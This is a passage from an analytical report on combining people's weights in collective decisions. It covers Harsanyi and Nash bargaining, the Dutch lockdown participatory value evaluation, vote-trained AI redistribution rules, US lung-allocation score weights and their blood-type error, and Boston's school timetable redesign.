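Arrow's procedures use only rankings because he doubted that anyone could meaningfully add one person's satisfaction to another's. Councils do something like that addition whenever they average their members' weights. The five members value a point of coverage at 400, 800, 1,000, 1,500 and 4,000 boardings. The council would choose D if it used the average, 1,540, and B if it used the median, 1,000. The fifth member could raise the average to 3,740 and get E by claiming a value of 15,000.

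The average also depends on how the analyst phrases the question. If members state how many points of coverage they would give up for a thousand boardings, their answers are 2.5, 1.25, 1, 0.67 and 0.25. The average is 1.13, or about 880 boardings a point, which selects B. The median selects B with either phrasing.

When each member scores the plans from 0 to 1 and the council averages the scores, it assumes that the difference between their own best and worst plans matters equally to every member. A member who would barely notice the difference between A and E counts as much as one who would have to move house.

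In 1955 John Harsanyi gave conditions under which the council has to add. Suppose every person ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of their scores for the possible results, weighted by probability. Suppose the council does so too, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever everybody else is. Then the council's score must have the form

a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where uᵢ is person i's score and the a's and b are constants. The council's score can depend only on people's scores, since it is indifferent whenever they all are. A coin toss between two policies gives each person the average of two scores, and it must give the council the average of its own two. A formula that preserves averages like this has to be a weighted sum.

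Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the a's. Suppose one member scores B 10 points above D, and another scores D 6 points above B. With equal weights, B wins. If all the second member's scores were doubled, they would describe that member's choices just as well, including choices between gambles, but D would win by 12 to 10. Somebody has to decide how one member's points compare with another's, because observing what people choose for themselves can't settle it.

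The conditions also face objections. Amartya Sen argued that scores inferred from gambles may reflect how people feel about risk rather than how well off they are. Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that if two equally needy people want one indivisible benefit, tossing a coin seems fairer than choosing one of them, but a weighted sum that counts them equally gives both methods the same score. Diamond's objection is hard to dismiss when a council is allocating something scarce, since people who lose a fair draw have at least had a chance.

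### Bargaining

Edgeworth had left open where on the contract curve two bargainers would settle. John Nash proposed an answer in 1950 that avoids comparing people but requires knowing what each side gets if talks fail. If the sides' scores after a breakdown are d₁ and d₂, Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

among agreements that leave neither side worse off than a breakdown would. Doubling one side's scores doubles every product, so the choice of scale makes no difference. Nash proved that this is the only solution with that property that is also undominated, treats identically placed sides alike, and doesn't change when other agreements drop off the table. The proof allows the sides to agree on lotteries, so it also assumes that their scores describe how they feel about risk.

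Suppose one party on the council cares only about boardings and the other only about coverage, and each party's score rises linearly with its objective. If talks fail, a reduced service will carry 40,000 passengers a day and reach 40 per cent of residents. The product of the parties' gains over this fallback is 30 × 44 = 1,320 for plan D and 52 × 24 = 1,248 for B, and D's is the highest of the five plans, so they agree on D. (With lotteries, they would agree on a 58 per cent chance of D and a 42 per cent chance of B.) If the reduced service would instead carry 60,000 passengers, the product is 32 × 24 = 768 for B and only 10 × 44 = 440 for D, so the first party's better fallback moves the agreement in its favour.

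This makes Nash's solution more plausible as a prediction than as an ideal of fairness. A party that would do well without a deal gets more, whatever the reason, and a party may gain by making failure worse for its opponent. The solution also requires both sides to agree on what would happen without a deal. If each expects to win in court, as the Colorado River states may have done, there may be no agreement that both would accept.

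### 30,000 advisers on a lockdown

These rules take preferences as given, but a government often doesn't know what its citizens would want if they saw the trade-offs. Dutch researchers developed participatory value evaluation to find out. Participants see the options a government is considering, their effects and a limit on resources, and then recommend a set of options. *An introduction to Participatory Value Evaluation* (Mouter, Koster and Dekker, 2019) contrasts this with cost-benefit analysis, which bases its values on people's preferences as consumers.

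The best-known case began in April 2020, when the Netherlands was planning to relax its first Covid-19 lockdown. Mouter, Hernandez and Itten drew up eight possible relaxations with help from officials and academics (*Public participation in crisis policymaking*, 2021). Participants could recommend none of them, or any combination that added no more than 50 per cent to the pressure on the health system. They saw estimates of each option's effect on deaths above and below the age of 70, lasting physical and mental injuries, and the number of households losing income. The researchers varied these figures between participants to learn how much each effect mattered to them. For example, they told some participants that reopening "contact professions", such as osteopathy and tattooing, would cause 200 extra deaths among the over-70s, and told others it would cause 1,000.

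Within six days, 3,358 people from a representative panel and 26,293 volunteers took part. Most wanted to relax some restrictions, but not enough to overload hospitals. The panel's recommendations would have added 28 per cent to the pressure on hospitals on average, and the volunteers' 32 per cent. Reopening contact professions was the most popular choice in both groups. Only 20 per cent of the panel wanted to reopen bars, restaurants and entertainment, and 45 per cent opposed it.

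Mouter and colleagues then inferred participants' weights by fitting a statistical model to their choices, as in a choice experiment. They estimated that participants valued preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as much as preventing 168 among older people. The published standard errors give a range of roughly 90 to 250 for the second figure if the two underlying estimates are treated as independent, so the evidence that participants distinguished between the age groups at all is borderline. The model's best combination was to reopen contact professions and most businesses and let close relatives from different households meet, which would add 32 per cent to the pressure. With the most pessimistic estimates, only the contact professions would reopen.

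That combination depends on averaging and on the assumptions described above. It also pools the two samples, and 89 per cent of the pooled participants are volunteers. Correcting for the surplus of highly educated participants did not change the result, but no such correction can remove every difference between volunteers and other people.

The written reasons may have been more useful than the weights. Several scientists had favoured lifting all restrictions in the northern provinces, where there were few infections. Of 600 participants whose reasons the researchers counted, 122 said this would be unenforceable and 113 said it would undermine solidarity. Many also disliked exempting people with immunity, partly because it would divide society. Equal treatment was not among the effects participants had seen figures for, so their reasons identified an objective missing from the frontier.

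On 6 May, the day it received the final results, the Dutch government announced that contact professions would reopen first. Mouter and colleagues say they don't know whether the results influenced the decision, and the timing suggests that ministers had largely decided already. About 80 per cent of participants called the exercise a good way to involve citizens in this decision. But 69 per cent thought expert advice should count for more than theirs, and only 18 per cent said taking part would make them more likely to follow the rules.

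Dutch authorities have continued to use the method. *Who is listening?* (De Vries, Mouter and colleagues, 2026) compares seven cases from energy policy. Participedia, a database of public participation, describes a 2025 case on migration and asylum reception in Sint-Michielsgestel, which was not formally evaluated. *Participation Builds Trust, Not Framing* (Goes, Thépaut and colleagues, 2026) reports from a national experiment that asking people to weigh trade-offs may build more trust than persuasive messages do. These are promising signs, but some of the researchers work for Populytics, a company that helps run such exercises, and independent evidence about effects on policy would be more convincing.

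### Citizens' assemblies

Participants in these surveys decide alone. In a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group, usually of 15 to 100 people according to Mouter and colleagues, hears from experts and discusses the options before making recommendations. Members can question a forecast or ask why an objective is missing, which they can't do in an online form. Assemblies are slow. Ireland's assembly took more than a year to produce its recommendations on abortion, and a French convention on climate policy lasted six months. When an American project asked 260 citizens how to control a flu pandemic, the discussions took a month, but the whole project took eight months.

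Deliberative polls, a shorter format, provide some of the clearest evidence about explicit trade-offs. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies invited random samples of customers to spend a weekend comparing coal, gas, renewable energy and conservation, including their costs. James Fishkin, who devised the format, reports that the share willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose on average from 52 to 84 per cent. So people's priorities can change substantially when they see costs and discuss them. The polls can't show how much of the change came from the cost figures, the discussion or the organisers' choice of material.

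Discussion could help majority voting without producing agreement. If people come to see an issue as a choice along one line, their preferences may become single-peaked even while their favourites stay far apart. Christian List and colleagues, including Fishkin, reported in 2013 that deliberative polls moved participants towards single-peaked preferences, mainly on issues that had received little public attention. Ingham (2013) found neither good theoretical reason nor solid evidence to think that deliberation has this effect. Trade-off analysis can also work against it, because an analyst who adds a third or fourth objective gives an assembly a fuller picture but also more lines along which to disagree.

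### Training a rule to win votes

The AI Economist's tax schedule maximised a formula its designers had chosen. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep mechanism design* that its marginal rates exceeded 50 per cent at every income and reached 80 per cent for lower earners, and that voters would be unlikely to accept such rates. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried using votes as the objective instead in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*.

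Groups of four people played an investment game for money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same number, between 2 and 10. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a redistribution rule shared it out. Sharing it equally encourages players to contribute nothing and rely on the others' contributions. Paying players in proportion to what they put in removes that temptation but preserves the richer player's advantage. A third rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, which can discourage the richer player from contributing.

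Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these imitations, and tested it on new people, who tried two rules and voted for one. The learned rule won 66 per cent of votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against proportional shares and 54.5 per cent against the third rule, which it resembled. It differed from the third rule mainly in returning almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. When starting wealth was most unequal, it won 47 per cent of votes against the third rule, so neither had a clear lead.

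A second version, trained on simulated players who maximised their own winnings, favoured the poorer three and neglected the richest. Although those three formed a majority, the first version beat it with 57 per cent of votes, because the richest player stopped contributing and everyone lost out. The first version also won 63 per cent against people whom the researchers had trained and paid to win votes by sharing out the fund.

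The experiment avoided several problems of real elections. Voters compared only two rules, so majority preferences could not form a cycle. The group's chance of playing again under a rule equalled that rule's share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting dishonestly, and a minority kept some influence. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that training for majority support could harm minorities in other settings, and they present the method as a way to develop proposals for elected representatives to consider.

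In later work, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained a rule to maximise players' total earnings, rather than votes, from a shared pool that could run out if they returned too little. Players under this rule earned about 150 per cent more than those under the proportional rule, the most productive of three hand-made rules. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same, fell from just under 0.4 to just over 0.2. On average, the learned rule therefore dominated the proportional one on both earnings and equality. It cut off people who gave little, but only briefly, and was more generous when the pool was full. The researchers then wrote a simpler, explainable rule that imitated it. This rule performed about as well and was more popular with players, which suggests that people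 may care about understanding a rule as well as how much they earn under it.

Other work has returned to simulation. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a planner for larger networks of simulated players and again reduces what the planner learns to a readable rule. In one version of *LLM Economist*, workers vote each year on whether to keep the tax planner or replace it with a challenger, after both publish platforms. The voters are language models, so their approval is weak evidence of what people would accept.

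Tacchetti and colleagues describe a method that collects new votes from real people in each round of training. After about seven rounds, it produced a rule that was more popular than strong rules designed by people. But they warn that participants who know their behaviour will train a rule may try to influence it, much as a council member might exaggerate a weight. They also warn that votes alone leave out deliberation and representative leadership.

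## Allocating donor lungs in the United States

Since March 2023, the United States has ranked patients for donated lungs by a weighted score. A committee chose the weights partly by using computed trade-off curves. The network that runs the system publishes detailed results, so anyone can compare the trade-off the committee chose with the trade-off that resulted.

### Thirty-six classes

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) keeps the national waiting list. When a donor's lungs become available, its computer ranks the candidates, and the lungs go to the first one who accepts. Until 2023, the computer sorted candidates for an adult donor's lungs into 36 classes, which Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) describe in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*. Distance came first, so everyone at a hospital within 250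 nautical miles (463 km) of the donor ranked above everyone farther away, with five more zones beyond that. Within each zone, the classes separated candidates by age and by whether their blood type was identical to the donor's or only compatible. Medical need counted only within a class, mainly through a score from 0 to 100 that combined a patient's expected survival over the next year with and without a transplant.

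A patient 251 miles from the donor with a need score of 90, who might die soon without new lungs, could therefore rank below a patient 249 miles away with a score of 30. Distance overrode need when patients were in different zones and otherwise did not affect their ranking.

Stewart and colleagues worked out which weights would come closest to reproducing this ranking. They took 6,466 lists that the computer had produced for adult donors in 2018 and fitted a score to them. For an adult candidate it was

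0.040 × need score − 0.007 × distance in nautical miles + 1.008 for an identical blood type (or − 1.008 for a compatible one).

By these figures, 25 points of medical need were worth 143 miles, and having the same blood type as the donor was worth 288. The fitted score ranked candidates much as the old rules did (the average correlation was 0.93), but without the boundaries. A patient with a need score of 90 at 251 miles scored 2.85, ahead of one with a need score of 50 at 200 miles, who scored 1.61. The old rules ranked them the other way round. Stewart and colleagues point out that perhaps no policymaker intended these exchange rates.

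A federal regulation called the Final Rule made the zones hard to defend. According to *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, the rule requires allocation policies to rest on sound medical judgement, make the best use of organs, place them efficiently and share them fairly among those most in need, over as broad an area as feasible. It also limits how far geography can affect the ranking. These requirements conflict, and the rule doesn't specify how to balance them. In 2018 the network decided to rank candidates for every organ by a single score instead of by classes, starting with lungs. It calls this approach continuous distribution.

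A volunteer Lung Transplantation Committee, which includes clinicians and patients, drafts the allocation policy. The network's board of directors votes on it after public comment. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) ran the system under a federal contract. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients analyses the data and maintains the simulators. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees them all.

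### Asking what should matter

The new score gives each candidate a rating from 0 to 1 on each attribute, such as urgency or distance from the donor. It multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results, for a maximum of 100 points. People in the transplant community mostly agreed on which attributes to include but argued about the weights.

In 2020 the committee surveyed people directly about their priorities, using the pairwise comparisons of the analytic hierarchy process. It then compared the results with the weights that Stewart and colleagues had extracted from the old rules, to start a discussion of how much each attribute ought to count.

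A survey like this can show that people think urgency matters more than distance, but it can't show them how many patients would die, or how far lungs would travel, under the weights their answers produce. The weights in earlier sections of this report multiplied results, such as a town's daily boardings, while those in the lung score multiply features of a patient. The results of the lung score therefore depend also on who else is waiting, where donors die and which offers hospitals accept.

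A weight's size is only loosely connected to its effect, as two of the final weights show. Having once donated an organ carries a weight of 5, the same as blood type. But fewer than ten such donors joined the lung list in the period covered by OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, and all of them received transplants, so the network could double that weight and hardly change the number of deaths. Being under 18 carries a weight of 20, twice the original weight on distance. Yet children received fewer than 30 lung transplants in 2024, according to the OPTN/SRTR annual data report, while the weight on distance affects almost every offer. Setting the weight for children at double the weight for distance therefore doesn't make the system give children twice as much importance as travel, and it isn't clear what that would mean.

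### From weights to outcomes

Committees had usually chosen the weights by trial and error. They proposed a set, waited for the registry to simulate it, and revised it when they disliked something in the results. An earlier redesign of kidney allocation took a decade and well over 30 simulated policies.

Papalexopoulos and colleagues, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and UNOS, reversed the procedure so that the committee could discuss outcomes first and then use a computer to search for the weights. They used the registry's simulator to replay two years from 2009 to 2011, with 3,326 donated lungs and 6,546 candidates. They drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, simulated each set 20 times and averaged the results for each of 47 outcomes, including deaths, travel and differences between groups.

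Next they fitted a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the simulator that used piecewise-linear formulas to predict each outcome from the weights. On sets of weights held back for testing, the formulas explained between 85 and 99 per cent of the variation in each outcome. An optimiser could then find the best weights for a given set of targets in seconds, and one run of the simulator would check the answer.

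Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, describe the dashboard they built on this for UNOS. In their example, a user asks for the fewest deaths, subject to two limits: the median travel distance must be at most 200 nautical miles, and young children must receive at least as many transplants per year spent on the waiting list as under the old rules. The dashboard returns a set of weights that cuts simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932. If no weights can meet all the targets, it returns the ones that miss them by the least in total.

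The team drew a trade-off curve using the constraint method, minimising deaths on the waiting list under a series of caps on median travel distance. No policy on the curve could widen the gaps in transplant rates between blood types or between tall and short patients. The team also gave equal weight to a patient's expected survival without a transplant and after one, as the committee had asked.

The curve does not include survival after a transplant. This survival depends partly on each hospital's skill, which the data don't record, so Papalexopoulos and colleagues concentrated on outcomes they could predict better. That was sensible, but a quarter of the score rewards long survival after surgery, and the curve used to help choose the weight on distance shows only deaths before surgery.

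### The points the committee chose

Deaths fall along the curve as lungs travel farther, steeply at first and then hardly at all. The curve bends at a weight of about 10 per cent on "placement efficiency", the attribute that favours patients near the donor. Lower weights made lungs travel farther but saved few extra patients, while deaths rose quickly at higher weights. The bend was in about the same place when the team measured the cost of transport or the share of organs flown. The registry found the same pattern in patients from 2018 and 2019, and the committee chose a weight of 10 per cent.

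This point is the "knee" of the curve, so members who disagreed moderately about how many miles a life was worth could all accept it. Papalexopoulos and colleagues say the analysis made a potentially contentious conversation civil and evidence-based. They helped run the analysis, so they are not neutral, but the claim is plausible.

For each possible weight on being under 18, the team used the optimiser to find the other weights that would give children the lowest transplant rate. Children were then guaranteed at least that rate, whatever the other weights were. A weight of about 10 per cent guaranteed children under 12 the access they already had, and the guaranteed rate levelled off at 15 to 20 per cent. The committee chose 20 per cent, though UNOS staff had earlier thought that 30 might be needed.

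| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Expected survival over one year without a transplant (the shorter, the more points) | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Under 18 | 20 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 |
| Blood type | 5 |
| Immune sensitisation, which rules out some donors | 5 |
| Height | 5 |
| Has donated an organ while living | 5 |

In the survey, the weight on distance expressed how much distance ought to matter. By 2021 it was chosen for its simulated results, and 10 per cent was right because of the outcomes the simulator produced at that weight. The equal weights on survival before and after a transplant remained closer to a statement of principle. Choosing weights by their outcomes makes sense because patients live with the outcomes, not the formula. But a weight chosen this way is only as reliable as the simulator, while a judgement about what ought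 to matter can still hold if the forecast is wrong.

### Forecast and result

The MIT team's simulations projected about 20 per cent fewer deaths on the waiting list, or 118 over two years. The registry, using data on more recent patients, projected about 40 per cent fewer, or 175 over two years. The two counts of deaths aren't comparable because the patients were different.

OPTN has published the actual figures in stages, in *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy* and *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution*. Each compares a period just before 9 March 2023 with an equal period just after. A patient-year is one person waiting for one year.

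| Measure | Length of each period | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who died or became too sick for a transplant | 3 months | 52 | 30 |
| Patients who died or became too sick for a transplant | 6 months | 111 | 82 |
| The same, per 100 patient-years | 1 year | 24 | 17 |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years | 1 year | 281 | 327 |
| Median distance from donor to patient's hospital (nautical miles) | 3 months | 193 | 344 |
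| Median distance from donor to patient's hospital (nautical miles) | 6 months | 195 | 353 |

The one-year fall in the death rate was 29 per cent, between the two forecasts. The 18-month report also found a lower death rate than before the change, and survival six months after surgery was unchanged.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new score from everything else that changed in March 2023, so it can't confirm the forecast. The three-month figures compare a winter with a spring, and the season matters for people with failing lungs. The one-year figures avoid that problem, but surgeons also had more lungs to transplant after the change. Transplants of lungs alone rose from 1,387 to 1,543 between the two six-month periods, according to OPTN (2023), and OPTN/SRTR report that the supply of donors had grown considerably by 2024. More lungs would have saved lives under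 the old rules too, whereas the simulations assumed a fixed supply.

The travel forecast was much less accurate. At a weight of 10 per cent, the MIT team's simulated median distance was about 175 nautical miles, close to the 167 they give for the old rules. The actual median rose by about four-fifths. The registry had expected some increase, but the curve on which the committee found its bend had placed the chosen policy near the old distance. Papalexopoulos and colleagues had warned that their predictions would become less reliable as policies moved away from existing travel distances, but said the 10 per cent weight avoided this problem. That claim relied on the travel forecast, which proved wrong. They had also warned that the simulator assumes hospitals accept and decline offers as they did under earlier rules, which may partly explain the error. The bend may still be at 10 per cent,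 but nobody has confirmed this by redrawing the original curve with hospitals' current behaviour.

### The blood-type error

Type O lungs are compatible with everyone, but patients with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, who make up half of all donors. The old rules protected type O patients by offering lungs first to people with the donor's blood type. The new score dropped this protection so that a type A patient in very urgent need could receive type O lungs ahead of a type O patient who could wait. To compensate, it gave type O patients extra points.

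The extra was tiny. If q is the share of donors whose blood type rules a patient out, the rating for blood type was

(100^q − 1) / 99.

For type O, q is 0.50 and the rating is 0.091, so the weight of 5 gave type O patients 0.455 points out of 100. Only a patient incompatible with every donor would have earned all 5 points, so the published weight overstated the real importance of blood type about elevenfold.

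The committee had considered giving type O patients a bigger bonus but decided this would be unfair to other patients, because the registry's 2021 simulations showed the type O transplant rate rising under every option being considered. Papalexopoulos and colleagues had also plotted transplant rates by blood group for 10,000 random policies, and the gaps between groups widened as the weight on biological disadvantages grew. The committee used that plot to help justify a low weight for blood type.

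After the new score took effect, type O patients' transplants fell from 308 to 276 in three months, while transplants rose for every other blood type (Swanner 2023, *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*). Type O patients were about half of the waiting list, but their share of transplants fell from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent. The share of type O donors' lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3 to 67.5 per cent. Type O patients were waiting longer and were sicker than others by the time of surgery.

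When registry staff looked for the reason, they found that their simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so the extra type O transplants in the forecast were ones no surgeon would perform. According to Swanner, the error was in the registry's 2021 model. The MIT team had used an older version, from 2015, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether that version had the same error. The registry's forecast of 40 per cent fewer deaths came from the faulty model, so it may have been too optimistic.

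A better surrogate would not have caught the registry's mistake. The MIT team's formula for the gap between blood types explained 98 per cent of the variation in the simulator's output, but that does not show that the simulator matched what happens in hospitals. A much simpler test, counting the simulated transplants between incompatible people, would have caught the mistake, because there should have been none and there were many.

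The committee proposed corrected points on 24 August 2023. The board approved them on 22 September, after a two-week comment period, and they took effect five days later. The new points rescale the ratings so that type O patients receive the full 5 points, and they follow a flatter curve for the other blood types.

| Blood type | Compatible donors (%) | Points in March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
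|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50 | 0.455 | 5 |
| B | 62 | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 86 | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared adult patients in the six and a half months before the correction with those in the six and a half months after. They adjusted for urgency, expected survival, height, sensitisation and hospital. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29 per cent (uncertainty range 13 to 47), but at the same level of need it was still the lowest of any blood type.

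They then estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start, holding the total number of transplants fixed. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants, type A patients 48 fewer and type B patients 10 fewer. Total deaths would have been nearly the same (104.6 against 104.5), with about five fewer among type O patients and five more among types A and B. Lyden and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and each total has an uncertainty range of about 90 to 119, so a modest change in deaths is possible.

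If the estimate is right, the corrected score comes close to dominating the original. It narrows the gap between blood types without increasing total deaths, and the gap between tall and short patients narrowed too, although nobody had changed the points for height. The correction probably saved a few patients with type O blood, but a few with type A probably died who would have lived under the original score.

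In October 2025, after the correction, the committee was again preparing a plan to improve access for type O patients, according to OPTN (2025).

### From 10 per cent to 15

By then another problem had taken priority. The regional organisations that recover organs and offer them to hospitals are supposed to follow the ranking, but they sometimes skip candidates. In 2024 they placed about 15 per cent of lungs out of sequence. HRSA noticed that the practice had grown since the new score was introduced and suspected that the score had made the lists too cumbersome. The median number of hospitals represented among the first 25 candidates had risen from about 8 to 15. One organisation's representative said that reaching the twentieth candidate could take more than 11 hours, because each hospital has time to consider each offer.

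The 2021 trade-off curves measured travel by distance, cost and the share of organs flown, but they did not count how many hospitals someone would have to contact. That number turned out to matter, and the network now wanted to add it as an objective after already choosing a point on the curves.

In October 2025 the board asked the committee to consider giving more weight to placement efficiency. New simulations suggested that, with the existing distance scales, this would shorten journeys but probably increase deaths on the waiting list and widen the gap for type O patients. According to the OPTN (2025) summary of its 30 October meeting, the committee treated deaths as a constraint and opposed any change to the score that was expected to increase them.

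On 17 November the committee considered three options. The option with the mildest effect on children raised the weight on distance to 15 per cent and sharply cut the points for hospitals more than 400 miles away. In simulation it shortened the median journey by about 100 miles and slightly increased deaths, by less than the margin of error. According to the OPTN (2025) summary of the meeting, committee members said that compliance had already improved over two months without any change, and that most skipping happened near the top of the list, before the number of hospitals could matter much. A registry representative thought more weight on distance might backfire if hospitals sought other ways to get lungs for short patients and those with type O blood.

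HRSA's representative replied that skipping had affected about 90 per cent of people on the waiting list across all organs and exposed the network to lawsuits, whose costs took money from patients. The representative also called the forecast of extra deaths partly speculative, since the data came from a year when many lungs were allocated out of ranking order. This is a fair criticism of the whole method, because a frontier computed on the assumption that everyone obeys the rules describes policies that nobody is fully carrying out.

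Both sides were selective about evidence. The HRSA representative correctly said that the fall in deaths couldn't be credited solely to the new score, but the evidence that skipping had risen was also a before-and-after comparison. The agency's one better piece of evidence was that compliance had worsened most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score changed allocation most, and less in the West. Researchers could test the fall in deaths the same way, by comparing regions.

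Twelve committee members voted for no change. When asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on a change, nine chose the 15 per cent version and three abstained. Three days later the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight to 15 per cent as an emergency measure, according to the OPTN (2025) summary of its meeting. OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the network has applied the measure. Every other weight shrank by one eighteenth to make room, so a weight of 25 became 23.6 and the 5 points for type O became 4.7. The measure expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently.

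The dispute has also affected the allocation of other organs. Papalexopoulos and colleagues had extended their work to kidneys, pancreases, hearts and livers, and in 2023 the network was developing scores for all of them. By November 2025 it had paused that development, and at a meeting that month board members discussed what the lung decision would mean for restarting it. The most advanced kidney work reported at the meeting was on a faster way to place hard-to-place kidneys, which is a response to skipping rather than a new score.

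### Who counted as the public

The network's policy process is open to surgeons, patients, living donors, donors' families and the general public. In 2020, survey respondents rated how important each attribute was, before anyone could show them the consequences. The committee then studied the trade-off curves and chose the points. The wider public commented on the finished proposal in August 2021. People outside the committee were therefore consulted about weights, but the committee mostly made the choice among outcomes itself, even though the MIT team thought outcomes were what ordinary stakeholders were best able to discuss.

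Later rounds gave the public less opportunity to comment. Type A patients, who stood to lose from the blood-type correction, had two weeks to object. The network held no comment period before the vote in November 2025, but collected comments afterwards, until 3 July 2026. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* shows the comments that arrived on the last day. A transplant recipient, a patient waiting for lungs and the University of Minnesota's transplant programme all objected. Some letters used the same wording because the Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) supplied a template. Two organ procurement organisations accepted the board's right to decide but asked it to explain why it had departed from the committee's advice.

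That request seems reasonable, because the board overruled the committee on two separate matters. The first was a forecast of who would die, which lung specialists know more about than a general board does. The second was whether orderly allocation is worth a small increase in the risk of death. Neither specialists nor a federal agency worried about lawsuits has special authority on that question. Patients and the public could have chosen a point on the trade-off curve if someone had shown it to them.

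The curve's vertical axis showed deaths on the waiting list, so it excluded people whose doctors never refer them for a transplant. The simulator does not include these people whatever weights are chosen, so even a perfect consultation about the curve would have left them out.

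## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

Every family can see at once what it would gain or lose from a new school timetable, whereas few lung patients could work out what a new weight on distance would mean for them. In December 2017, Boston published a timetable designed with help from MIT researchers, then withdrew it about two weeks later. San Francisco worked with two of the same researchers and changed its school start times in 2021.

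### Why start times and bus routes are one problem

Suppose three schools each need ten buses. If they all start at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, ten buses can serve all three if each bus can get from one school to the next school's first stop in time. A district that moves its high schools from 7:30 to 8:30 must therefore move other schools to 7:30 or pay for more buses.

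The reason to start high schools later is to let teenagers sleep more. Puberty shifts the body clock, so teenagers struggle to fall asleep early, and the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that middle and high schools start no earlier than 8:30 a.m. *Rural School Bus Routing and Scheduling* (2025) notes that the social drawbacks of changing schedules make a later start impractical for many districts. Reusing buses also saves less where students live far apart, because the buses drive long distances empty between trips.

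Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the method they developed for Boston. For each school, a program assigns students to stops and links the stops into trips. It prepares several sets of trips, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides, because the best set for one school may fit badly with the other schools' trips. The program then picks one set per school so that the whole district needs as few buses as possible. In tests, having two sets to choose from improved the results by 20 per cent.

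Computing full routes for every possible timetable would take far too long, so the researchers used an approximation to choose start times. If t(S) is the start time of school S, the score to minimise is

the sum over schools of c(S, t(S)) + the sum over pairs of schools of c(S, t(S), S′, t(S′)).

The first sum contains penalties for giving a school a particular time, such as the number of teenagers who would start before 8:00. The second contains penalties for the pair of times given to two schools, mainly for how hard it is to serve both with the same buses. The program picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while holding the rest fixed, and repeats this until the score stops improving. Changing one school at a time worked nearly as well as changing several, as long as the program ran several times from different starting points.

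When the program stops, changing one school's start time alone cannot improve the total score. A school that asks for an exception will therefore usually appear to be making the schedule worse for the others, even if the score leaves out the reason for its request.

Each set of weights on the penalties produces one timetable. Bertsimas and colleagues varied the weights to explore tens of thousands of trade-offs for Boston, though weighted sums can miss timetables on parts of the frontier that curve inward.

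### Fifty fewer buses

Boston worked on its school bus routes first. The district's annual transport costs had risen by $33 million since 2011, according to *Transportation Challenge*, Boston Public Schools' page for a public contest it held in 2017. The MIT team won, and its program planned the routes in about 30 minutes, a job that had taken ten people more than 3,000 hours by hand, according to INFORMS's *2019 Edelman Finalist Boston Public Schools* (2019).

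Without changing any start times, the program found routes that needed 530 buses instead of 650. To ease the transition, the district took only 50 buses off the road in the first year, and saved almost $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. In 2019 the district was still running the program each summer and adjusting the routes by hand during the year, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019).

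The new routes brought Boston closer to its frontier with little apparent harm to families. Changing start times was harder because any new timetable would leave some families worse off.

### Boston's new timetable

The old start times dated mostly from 1990. The district had divided its schools among 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 starts and planned to rotate them every five years, but never did. By 2017, 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, and 33 per cent of elementary students finished after 4:00. Elementary schools tended to start later in richer neighbourhoods.

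The district surveyed families and staff about their preferred start times. Most liked times between 8:00 and 8:30, but preferences varied widely, even within a single school. Raising the overall satisfaction score by one point could require dozens more buses. People agreed more easily on broad aims. The district drew four from its consultations: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special-needs students, and transport savings to spend in classrooms. It wanted to achieve all four equitably.

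On 6 December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a policy of pursuing these aims in future timetables. Families first saw their schools' new times the next day, although some later accounts describe the vote as approving the timetable itself.

The timetable did very well on the approved objectives. Only 6 per cent of high school students would start before 8:00, and 15 per cent of elementary students would finish after 4:00. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that it would free up to $18 million for classrooms. But WBUR (2017) reported that 105 of the city's 125 schools would get new times. Some elementary schools would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30.

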